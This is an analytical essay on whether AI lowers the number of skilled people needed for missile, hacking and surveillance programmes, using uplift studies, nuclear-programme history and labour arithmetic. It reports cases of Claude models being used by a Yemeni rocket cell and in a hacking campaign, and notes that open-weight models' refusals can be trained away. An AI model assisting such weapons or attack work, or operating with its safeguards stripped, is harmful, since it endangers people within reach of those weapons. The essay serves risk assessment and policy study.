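# Does AI reduce the number of skilled people needed for advanced military projects?

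## The claim and its four premises

Advanced military projects, such as guided missiles, large hacking operations or the tracking of people for an intelligence service, have usually required more trained specialists than many states and armed groups could find. Some AI developers and security writers now argue that artificial intelligence makes this shortage less of an obstacle. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *Using AI for Weapons Development* that AI systems "democratize expertise and capability." An essay in the defence publication War on the Rocks (2026) predicts that AI, together with better robotics, sensors and energy production, will let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence effectively and from a distance.

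Suppose a small group has rocket motors, airframes, off-the-shelf electronics and a few engineers who understand them, but nobody who can write the code that keeps the vehicle stable and steers it. Ten years ago such a group could recruit programmers, train its own, ask a foreign patron for them or settle for an unguided weapon. The question is whether an AI model now gives it another way to get that code. At least one group has tried. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Anthropic's Claude models "in place of human software engineers", though its one reported test-firing of a guided rocket appears to have failed.

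### What the skilled work consists of

A weapons programme employs people to do several kinds of work. Researchers find out whether an idea can work, and designers turn it into drawings and specifications. Programmers write the code that reads the sensors and steers the vehicle. Test engineers plan and run trials and work out why something went wrong. Production staff make the same article hundreds of times to the same tolerance. Managers write proposals, secure funding, buy parts and make sure that different teams' components fit together. Intelligence and hacking units employ analysts and operators where a missile programme employs machinists, and they do very little production.

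Current AI models take in and produce text, images and code, which already covers much of that list. An AI agent is a model that carries out many steps with tools, such as writing a program, running it and correcting it, under limited human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition the ability to hand tasks to other agents, so one person can direct something like a small team.

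The misuse that Anthropic reported covered a range of tasks. One user in China had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapons system, critique each draft as a hostile reviewer, and help prepare the test plan. A buyer in Russia used Claude to do the work of a procurement clerk. Most of this is office work, which makes up a large part of weapons programmes.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) provides a rough measure of speed for intelligence work. In its tests, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case ran to about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, delivered a complete assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were synthetic and not fully realistic,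 so the speed is probably a better guide to real work than the accuracy scores are. Even if a model writes the code for an airframe's flight computer, people still have to do the physical work of building the airframe.

### Uplift, and compared with what

The usual word for the help that AI gives is *uplift*: how much more a person or group achieves with AI than they would have achieved with the other tools open to them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, proposed to measure it as a ratio,

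U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI),

so that a value of 1 means no help and a value of 5 means five times the performance. The people without AI keep their search engines, public documents and ordinary software. This matters more than it may seem to, because the size of the uplift depends on what stands below the line.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rocket group's engineers would need 24 months to write the steering software with a search engine and textbooks, 12 months if they started from a free open-source autopilot, and 6 months with two hired contractors. With an AI agent, they would also need 6 months. Measured by speed, the AI agent's uplift is 4 compared with the search engine and textbooks, 2 compared with the open-source code, and 1, meaning no uplift, compared with the contractors. A headline could accurately use any of these figures.

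Disputes about AI and weapons are often about this denominator. In a comment on Schneier's post about the Yemen cell, Clive Robinson objected that building a guidance system around a mobile phone is a second-year undergraduate group project and that anyone can get the code without AI, which is an argument for the open-source baseline. Hired help came up in an earlier dispute, over a hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to Chinese hackers using Claude. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell of the security firm Sophos inferred that the attackers had used existing tools and replaced the human who would normally operate them with an AI agent. Mitchell meant to play down the campaign, and his point does make it less significant for defenders looking for new techniques. But replacing the operator is exactly the effect at issue when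 asking how many skilled people a project needs.

Whether the baseline should include hired help depends on who is using the model. A defence ministry can usually hire programmers, so the model gives it a modest saving. A clandestine group has to find a programmer who is competent, willing and discreet, and may have nobody to ask, so the same model may give it help it could not otherwise get.

A trial at Amazon shows that leaving out the baseline can be misleading. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans, on paper only, for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used an unreleased AI model and others an ordinary search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which had been used. The specialists rated the model's instruction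 as expert-level in 19 per cent of the AI-assisted biological plans and 69 per cent of the chemical ones, with the other two domains in between. A test of the model alone would have raised the alarm in all four domains. Compared with the search-engine plans, however, the AI-assisted plans were better by the study's standard only in the radiological domain, and Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model before wider release. The standard was strict, because the gain had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an old plan. The other three results therefore do not prove that the model had no effect, but they do show that expert-sounding output is not a measure of uplift.

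Baselines also differ in date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, compares the company's models with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Uplift measured against that fixed baseline should grow as models improve. Other evaluators measure marginal risk, comparing a new model with whatever people can already use. Because this baseline moves, every release can look harmless even as total uplift grows. The moving baseline makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one more model, but judging whether AI as a whole has changed who can run a weapons programme requires a comparison with a world without AI.

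*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, speed up the moving baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent one, from the American company Reflection, that refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in the company's tests. That figure applies only to the model as released. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that users can train such behaviour away, and that the developer can neither watch what they do nor recall the model. Anything an open-weight model can do therefore becomes part of the baseline of tools that everyone has.

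### Novices, experts and hybrids

Uplift also depends on who receives it. *Novice uplift* goes to people without training in the task, and *expert uplift* goes to people already trained in it. *Force multiplication* means that the same people produce more, rather than that untrained people become able to do the work.

AI companies define novices and experts differently. Zhang collected the wording of twelve developers' safety policies. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background in the field, and Microsoft defines an expert as someone with a PhD-level education. Several policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them further. Most of the Amazon participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. So a novice in this literature is usually closer to a science student than to a typical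 member of the public, and results for novices may be weak evidence about people with no training.

The group with the rocket fits neither label well, because its engineers are experts in airframes and novices in guidance software. They can't write the code, but they can tell when a vehicle flies badly, and they know roughly what a sensible answer would look like. Anthropic observed that the people in its weapons-development cases were building software for hardware they already had and understood. This seems to be the kind of actor found in real cases, and trials that recruit pure novices or pure experts may well miss it.

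### Two versions of the claim

People who say that AI reduces the need for skilled staff can mean either of two things.

In the first version, a capable organisation needs fewer people for the same project. A design bureau that would have assigned sixty engineers to a missile assigns forty, or keeps the sixty and finishes sooner. This is force multiplication, and it affects budgets, schedules and how much weaponry or intelligence a state can produce.

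In the second version, AI enables an organisation to do a project that it could not do at all before. The denominator in Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio is then zero and U becomes infinite, which they treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. The flag indicates a new capability but is little guide to the size of the change, since a group that succeeds once in a thousand attempts with AI, and never without it, also has an infinite U. The concern here is proliferation, the spread of a weapon or military capability to states or groups that lacked it.

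The two versions call for different evidence. A trial in which professional programmers finish their work faster supports the first but doesn't settle the second. The boundary between them is blurred, though, because "could not do it" often means "could not do it in any reasonable time". If a project takes 60 person-years of work, four engineers need 15 years, and in practice they never start. If AI makes them five times as productive, they need three years. The organisation can then do a project it could not do before, even though the AI need not do anything an engineer couldn't. The same difficulty arises in OpenAI's policy, which tracks only dangers that are "net new". It counts an outcome as new if it could not have been achieved with existing tools at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, so a large enough saving counts as a new capability.

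### The four premises

The argument from better AI to a changed military world has four premises:

1. Lack of skilled people is what stops or slows many programmes.
2. AI can do, or speed up, enough of the skilled work to matter.
3. The organisation can obtain everything else it needs.
4. The gain goes more to weak actors than to strong ones.

Writers on the subject take the premise about scarce skill for granted more often than the other three. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that capability has constrained mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has. Anthropic makes a related point about surveillance, that the cost of analysts' time protects most people from intelligence services, since much of the data can already be bought or collected. Both claims are plausible, but capability includes more than skill, and a group with enough engineers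 may still lack money, materials or a safe place to work. If skill is not the *bottleneck*, meaning the input whose shortage limits the pace of work, AI may still cut an existing programme's payroll, but it won't make the programme much faster or bring new organisations into the field.

Both versions depend on the claim about what AI can do. The difficult word in that claim is "enough". A model that can only program greatly helps a group that lacks only programmers, but a group that lacks twelve kinds of specialist still needs the twelfth if AI can replace only eleven. The missing specialist may be the one whose skill is tacit knowledge, which is learned by practice or from colleagues and is hard to write down. A list of impressive model outputs does not establish that AI can do enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own weapons tests do not measure uplift directly. For biological and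 chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI lets novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches alone, and that some experts conclude this makes development somewhat easier.

"Everything else" covers many things. Zhang proposes to describe any hostile actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and how long it can wait. AI acts most directly on the first two, and an organisation must find most of the rest for itself. For weapons, Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. The organisation also needs access to the AI. A company can close the accounts of a group that uses its models for weapons work, and the group must then open new ones or use open-weight models instead. In Anthropic's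 tests, open-weight models were less capable than the best closed models but often still capable enough to cause concern. The second version of the claim fails for an organisation that cannot get these things. The first version is unaffected, because an established programme already has its factories and test ranges. The answer may also differ by field, as a hacking operation needs far fewer physical things than a missile does.

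The premise about who gains most concerns the balance between actors, and is easy to assume without noticing. Anthropic interprets its results as pointing to gains both for small groups, which acquire expertise they never had, and for states that run short of analysts and engineers. A rich military can buy more AI and has more hardware to use it on, but it may be slow to change. Its gains then depend on its *adoption capacity*, the money and organisational ability it needs to put an innovation to use. If strong actors gain at least as much as weak ones, the forecast that the gap between them will narrow is wrong. Proliferation would still be dangerous, because a group that acquires its first guided rocket becomes a greater threat to the town within range, regardless of how much a distant great power has gained.

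## Whether a shortage of experts is what holds weapons programmes back

The first of the four premises is that a lack of skilled people stops or slows many weapons programmes. These programmes employ many skilled people, but that alone does not show a shortage, since a state that needs three thousand specialists and can hire them all has enough. A programme supports the premise only if it had the money, materials and orders to go ahead but still had to wait for people who could do the work.

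The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes, because historians know them comparatively well and an American laboratory once ran an experiment on almost exactly this question.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Writers who treat expertise as the main barrier usually mean tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Polanyi had a political purpose. He wanted to keep governments from planning science, and a ministry can't direct knowledge that only practising scientists have. Historians and sociologists have since adopted the concept without necessarily sharing his politics.

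Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Its inventor, E. O. Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it. Physicists elsewhere could read them all, but often couldn't build a cyclotron until they brought in one of Lawrence's students.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists repeat one another's experiments, divided tacit knowledge into several kinds. People could write some of it down but never have, perhaps because nobody asked. Some is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Some belongs to a community, and newcomers learn it only by working there. Researchers dispute how much of this knowledge AI can pass on, but the most obvious candidate is the kind that people could have written down.

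Which skills are tacit also changes over time. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, which laboratories now buy and train someone to use. An expert whom a project needs now may therefore be unnecessary a decade later, with or without AI.

### The argument that the bomb could be forgotten

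MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if the nuclear powers stopped designing weapons and the existing designers trained no successors, then in an important though qualified sense the weapons "will have been uninvented". The physics textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

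Part of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the design laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. In *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the 1995 argument, MacKenzie attributes some of the growth to a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but puts more weight on engineering work that the physicists had expected to be simple.

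MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. By then the designers had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. A newcomer with a good physics degree needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and had given up. Estimates of the number of good designers in the whole country in the late 1980s ranged from fifty to seventy.

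The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 specialists. Officials questioned why he needed so many, but the laboratory eventually needed many times that number. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a detailed design that had already worked in a test, and Pakistani engineers reportedly took several more years to master it.

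The argument has weak points, most of which MacKenzie acknowledges. The designers were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress how much depended on experience (though colleagues who favoured the ban agreed). They also worked on advanced weapons, in which small errors matter more than in crude ones. Nearly every country in the record was also building the industry to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the dates don't show how long design alone would have taken. And every foreign programme's first test seems to have succeeded, which counts against the idea that outsiders can't do this work. Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which fits the record better than "uninvention" does.

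Another of MacKenzie's caveats is more relevant to AI. The physicists at Los Alamos may have lacked ordinary explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. MacKenzie doubts this, but admits that historians have not studied the question closely. If it is true, some of the 3,000 people there were needed because the physicists had not read the metallurgy literature, and an AI model trained on the literature of every field would have reduced the number needed.

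### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two physicists with new PhDs to produce a credible nuclear weapon design from public sources alone. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960 and analysts wondered which country would be the "Nth". A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. The laboratory had planned for a year, but the work took until the spring of 1967. It used only "three man years" of labour, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving documents.

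The managers took unusual care to stop weapons experts from passing on tacit knowledge. The three physicists could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but they could communicate only in writing with the committee of experts supervising them, so that no expert could give away an answer through a facial expression.

It is less certain that the design would have worked than popular accounts suggest. One of the physicists, David Dobson, recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, had told them it would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted this. Censors had removed the conclusions from the official report, but in what remained, two Livermore reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with the physicists' and that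 confidence in the predicted size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed that the explosion would have been a few kilotons at most, "if anything".

Documents released since then by the National Security Archive make it somewhat more likely that the experiment succeeded. In briefings to officials, Frank stated its success as an unclassified fact, and a State Department notice from the time called the design workable. But the notice was only an invitation to a briefing, and Frank is also the source of the Hiroshima remark, so the evidence for success still depends heavily on his account.

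Even on the favourable reading, the experiment covered a small part of a weapons programme. Nobody made any plutonium, machined a part or assembled anything. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had a reactor, processing plants and workshops, which would cost about $60 million to build and would employ several hundred people. If "several hundred" means 300, the design effort came to about one per cent of the labour those facilities would use in a year, and a perfect AI designer would have saved the Nth country that amount.

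Frank put the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have managed the design. Unlike Oppenheimer's staff, they also knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research in the relevant fields to draw on. If Frank was right, a very small team with those advantages could do the design work for a basic bomb by 1967, so the shortage of experts for that task was already mild long before chatbots could help.

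### Staff, time and results in past programmes

The table compares eight programmes. Most of the dates and staff numbers come from MacKenzie. The biological case comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which criticises the idea that new technology makes biological weapons easy for untrained people to produce.

| Programme | Duration | People | Result | Likely main limit | Source |
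|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, atomic bomb | 1942–45 | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos; 45,000 workers at the peak of reactor construction | Bomb | Bomb material | MacKenzie |
| Soviet Union, atomic bomb | 1945–49 | 70 specialists requested, many times that needed | Bomb | A new industry to build and staff | MacKenzie |
| Britain, atomic bomb | 1947–52 | More than 1,000 on the weapon by 1952 | Bomb | Skilled staff and bomb material | MacKenzie |
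| France, atomic bomb | 1955–60 | More than 750 in 1957, about three times that by 1959 | Bomb | Practical engineering | MacKenzie |
| South Africa, atomic bomb | 1971–79 | A relatively small secret programme | Bomb | Probably bomb material | MacKenzie |
| Iraq, atomic bomb | Mid-1970s to 1991 | Many scientists, too few with the right skills | No bomb | Skilled people, then bomb material | MacKenzie |
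| Libya, atomic bomb | Until 2003 | Nobody evidently able to use the equipment | No bomb | Skilled people | Dennis |
| Soviet Union, anthrax weapon at a second site | 5 years | Local staff without the designers' experience | Weapon | Know-how held elsewhere | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley |

The American programme, which had the largest staff in the table, needed more specialists than any of its founders had expected, but it found them. In 1945 it was held back by a shortage of fissile material, not of experts. Dennis notes that a year of production had yielded enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and that a second would not have been ready until January 1946.

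Britain's nuclear programme is better evidence that a shortage of experts holds programmes back. In 1944, planners first expected to need fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers. It had trouble getting them, partly because other government organisations with other priorities would not release skilled people. The country had the experts, but its officials disagreed about where they should work, so the problem was as much a failure of management as a shortage.

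South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is a reason not to take comfort from the large numbers. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi call the programme relatively small and say that it took some short cuts. Some of its skill came from South African engineers and technicians trained through foreign cooperation on nuclear power, which did not look suspicious. The programme took eight years, probably spent mostly on fissile material. In nearly every programme, material has taken far more money and labour than design.

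Iraq's nuclear weapons programme comes closest to a proper test. The government gave it high priority and ample money, and the country had a fairly large scientific workforce and plenty of computing power. Its agents bought specialised equipment from companies in six Western countries and Japan, and its researchers searched the open literature thoroughly. After about fifteen years, the programme had at least five designs on paper, but it had no final design and not enough material for a single bomb. MacKenzie quotes the judgement that a lack of skilled personnel was its "nuclear Achilles heel".

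Iraq had other setbacks too. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply plutonium, so Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which was harder. Dennis adds that Iraq chose an enrichment method from the 1940s that would never have supported a large arsenal. But Iraq's lack of skilled people slowed the enrichment as well as the design, so it would be misleading to blame a shortage of uranium without counting the shortage of experts as one of its causes.

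Libya is the extreme case of a weapons programme that relied on buying equipment. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis finds it "entirely unclear" who there could have used one. Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skilled task. This is the clearest nuclear example of a shortage of experts holding a programme back, but it gives little support to the idea that AI could remedy such a shortage, because Libya lacked nearly every kind of specialist at once.

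### Secrecy and organisation

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would object to the way the table counts people. She argues that a programme needs skills held by individuals, by teams and in the habits of whole organisations. A team knows more than its members do separately, and that extra knowledge tends to disappear when managers split the team up, even if every member stays in the profession.

Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which an institute in Russia had designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was to produce. The institute gave the plant samples and extensive written protocols, and had no need to hide anything from it because both belonged to the same state. The plant's staff still could not produce the weapon until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, people and surroundings then took three additional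 years of trials, and the result still differed from the original. The difficulty seems to have been that the people who knew how to make the weapon worked elsewhere, rather than a lack of money or willing scientists.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes have a harder time because most start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection, in ways that keep staff from learning from one another. The prospect of an inspection or a police raid can also make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its records. She names Iraq and the Soviet Union as examples, along with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum's attempts at biological weapons failed, and on this view hiring another biologist would not have prevented the interruptions.

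Export controls work partly because restricting goods can create a shortage of skilled people, as it probably did in Iraq. A programme that can't buy a matching set of equipment from one supplier has to combine parts from several, and making them work together takes more research and skill.

Her evidence is mostly biological, and living material is unusually sensitive to handling and local conditions. Her argument about teams and secrecy should still apply fairly well to rockets and electronics. Her argument about local conditions probably applies less well to software, because a flight computer runs the same code in Yemen as in California.

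### Complexity and stolen designs

Conventional weapons may follow the same pattern. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that a latecomer could copy a rival's aircraft or ships cheaply a century ago but no longer can, because weapons have become so much more complex. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that copying is still cheap, because the rival has already paid for the research.

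Their figures for aircraft are striking. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, one of the 1950s had tens of thousands, and one of the 2010s has about 300,000. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with parts already there, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. (The comparison flatters the argument a little, since the first figure covers only the initial design team and the second covers the whole project.)

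The more complex a weapon is, the more *absorptive capacity* a country needs to copy it. Gilli and Gilli use this term for the laboratories, test sites, trained workers and past experience that a country must have before it can use somebody else's design. In the First World War, car makers could switch to making aircraft engines within a year or so. Modern military work is too specialised for that, and shipyard workers need six to eight years to approach full productivity. Complexity also makes the knowledge more tacit and spreads it over more people, so a defector from a project with thousands of engineers can bring only a fraction of it.

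Stolen documents therefore help less than one might expect. The United States struggled even with its own documents when it tried to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s. Few records of the process existed, and nearly all the staff who understood it had left. Recovering it took about ten years and more than $90 million. Soviet spies obtained information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to produce them, a problem that extra design engineers would not have solved.

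Gilli and Gilli then compare two rising powers, Germany and China. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship and held back research on some of the technology. China had foreign partners, a booming economy and information stolen through very extensive cyber espionage, but its stealth fighter was still inferior to the American one twenty years after work on it began.

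The political scientist Robert Farley replied in a series of articles. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Farley pointed to export controls, intellectual property law and anti-proliferation treaties. Governments would hardly need treaties if technical difficulty were enough to stop weapons from spreading, and some of China's trouble may come from the law rather than from complexity. Farley also complained that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. A state that buys a finished missile doesn't need to be able to design one, although, as Dennis remarks of Libya, it may have nobody in its forces who can operate it.

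In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli discuss another objection, that China trails the United States in stealth but leads every other country.

Gilli and Gilli measure success as parity with the best aircraft in the world, so a programme that overtakes everyone except the leader still falls short, even though it has done well. Few of the actors in the debate about AI need parity. An armed group that wants to hit a town needs only a rocket good enough to do so, and the barrier Gilli and Gilli describe is much lower for such a group.

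Gilli and Gilli also report that design software failed to predict a problem with the American F/A-18 fighter, which the manufacturer had to solve with extensive ground and flight tests. They expected AI to complement human intuition without replacing it, but they were judging the AI of 2018, so that view now carries little weight. Their observation that software engineering causes most of the delays and problems in advanced weapons has aged better. If so, AI is strongest in the work that most often delays such projects, although much of the difficulty lies in making the software fit the aircraft.

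### Where skill is the limit and where it is not

The claim that a shortage of experts holds weapons programmes back is weakest for a basic nuclear weapon. A few able physicists could probably design one in the 1960s, and since then most of the money and labour has gone into the plants that make the fissile material. Those plants still need skilled people, as Iraq found, but the skill they need is in running an industrial process. The claim is also weak for rich states working openly on an urgent project, because they can hire or train the people they need.

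A shortage of expertise does hold back work on the most advanced aircraft and submarines, but AI has less scope to relieve it. Few organisations have already designed, tested and repaired several generations of the same kind of machine. A country could add a thousand competent engineers, human or artificial, and still lack the test results that an established firm learned from. Biological weapons programmes face a similar shortage on a smaller scale, since the scarce skill comes from handling the material and keeping a team together.

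The premise holds most simply where a group has the hardware, or can buy it, but lacks one or two kinds of specialist. The engineers in Yemen who had rockets but no programmers were in that position. Libya was not, because it had equipment on order but hardly any specialists of any kind. The premise should hold even more strongly for hacking and intelligence analysis, where computers and data are cheap and skilled people are almost the only thing an organisation can run short of.

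## How much smaller a team can become: the arithmetic

A group that uses AI to make up for a lack of programmers may still be unable to run the whole project with far fewer people. If a model makes programming five times faster, testing and building the vehicle still take as long as before.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers call the rule behind this Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine speeds up only the parts of a program that several processors can share, so the other parts soon set the pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how the company uses its own models, applies the same logic to organisations. For a project's labour, the formula is

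overall factor = 1 / sum(s_i / k_i)

where s_i is the share of the labour that goes into task i, and k_i is how many times faster people do that task with AI. A task that AI doesn't affect has a k of 1. Each fraction s_i / k_i is the labour still left in one task, and the sum is the labour left in the whole project.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guided missile takes 100 person-years: 40 of software, 20 of design analysis, 25 of testing and 15 of production. If AI makes the software work 5 times faster and the analysis 3 times faster, the software takes 8 person-years and the analysis about 6.7. Testing and production still take 40, so the total falls to about 54.7 person-years, a reduction by a factor of 1.8.

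A much better model would save little more labour. If AI made the software work 45 times faster instead of 5 times, the total would be about 47.6 person-years and the factor would be 2.1. If the software and the analysis took no labour, the 40 person-years of testing and production would remain, and the factor would be 2.5, the most that improvements in programming and analysis could achieve on this project.

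Somebody also has to check the AI's output. If that takes 10 person-years, the total rises to about 64.7 person-years and the factor drops to 1.5. With this mix of tasks, the four engineers imagined earlier would cut their 15 years of work to about ten, not three.

Even a modest overall factor can make a large difference to a weak organisation if AI does the work of the specialists it couldn't find. Spread over five years, the original project employs 20 people, of whom 12 are programmers and analysts and eight are testers and production workers. With AI, the project needs about five people in place of the 12, including two who do the checking, and it still needs the other eight. A design bureau that already employs all 20 can release seven. A clandestine group that could find the eight but only five of the 12 could not have staffed the project before, and now it can.

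Saving labour also doesn't necessarily shorten a project. If programmers write the steering code while a factory makes the airframes, and the airframes take longer, faster programming doesn't bring the first flight forward.

### Projects with a different mix of work

The result depends mostly on the share of labour that goes to each kind of work. The table applies the same speed-ups to three invented projects of 100 person-years each. It adds one person-year of checking for every six person-years that software and analysis took before the speed-ups, as in the missile example. The last column shows the factor if software and analysis took no labour and needed no checking.

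| Invented project | Software | Analysis | Testing | Production | Factor | Factor with checking | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hardware | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Guided missile | 40 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Nearly all software | 90 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 20 |

A basic nuclear weapon would be above the top row of the table. Based on figures from the Nth Country Experiment, even if design required no people, the team would shrink by a factor of only about 1.01.

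Some projects do fall near the bottom row. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* describes a Google demonstration in which AI agents built a computer operating system for less than $1,000, a job that would once have taken teams of engineers months. This is a favourable case for AI, because programmers have written many operating systems and published much of the code, and a demonstration doesn't have to keep working through years of use. Still, AI seems able to speed up every part of the job.

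Anthropic's essay says that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one, and that with further gains it might match an organisation of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under the formula, a tenfold factor requires AI to take over at least 90 per cent of the original labour, and a hundredfold factor requires 99 per cent. A software company might reach the tenfold factor, but a missile maker with 40 per cent of its labour in testing and production can't unless machines take over that work too.

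### The cost of checking

In the table, checking reduces the software project's factor the most, from 4.1 to 2.5. If people spend one hour checking for every six hours the work used to take, the work can never go more than six times faster, even with a model that answers instantly. This lowers the software project's upper limit from 20 to about 4.8.

Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers began to merge more code and human review became a new bottleneck. The company now has a Claude model read every proposed change first. When it applied this reviewer to old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. That is a real gain, because the company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

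Checking is easiest where a computer can score the answer. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, with fixed tests for correctness. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents did nearly everything else.

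However, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and a weapons programme should expect the same problem. Engineers can score steering code in a simulator thousands of times a day, but the simulator contains only what they knew to put into it, so they still need flight tests to find out whether the code works.

A team also needs someone who can recognise a wrong answer when no computer can. Anthropic tested this, in effect, with records of its researchers' work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, showed Claude models only what had happened up to then, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions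 were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would correct many mistakes but spoil many good decisions, so the gain depends on knowing which decisions are mistakes. This may partly explain why Claude does more work per instruction for people who know the field, as Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports.

Test flights are an expensive way for the rocket engineers to check code. Every error they miss before launch destroys a rocket, and they can't tell from a crash whether the software or the hardware was at fault.

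### Coordination

Amdahl's law understates what AI can save in one respect, because it adds up labour as if people in larger teams didn't have to spend more time coordinating. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people on a complicated project spend much of their time keeping one another informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so a team of twenty has 190 pairs and a team of eleven has 55. Brooks concluded that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need teaching and everyone has more people to talk to.

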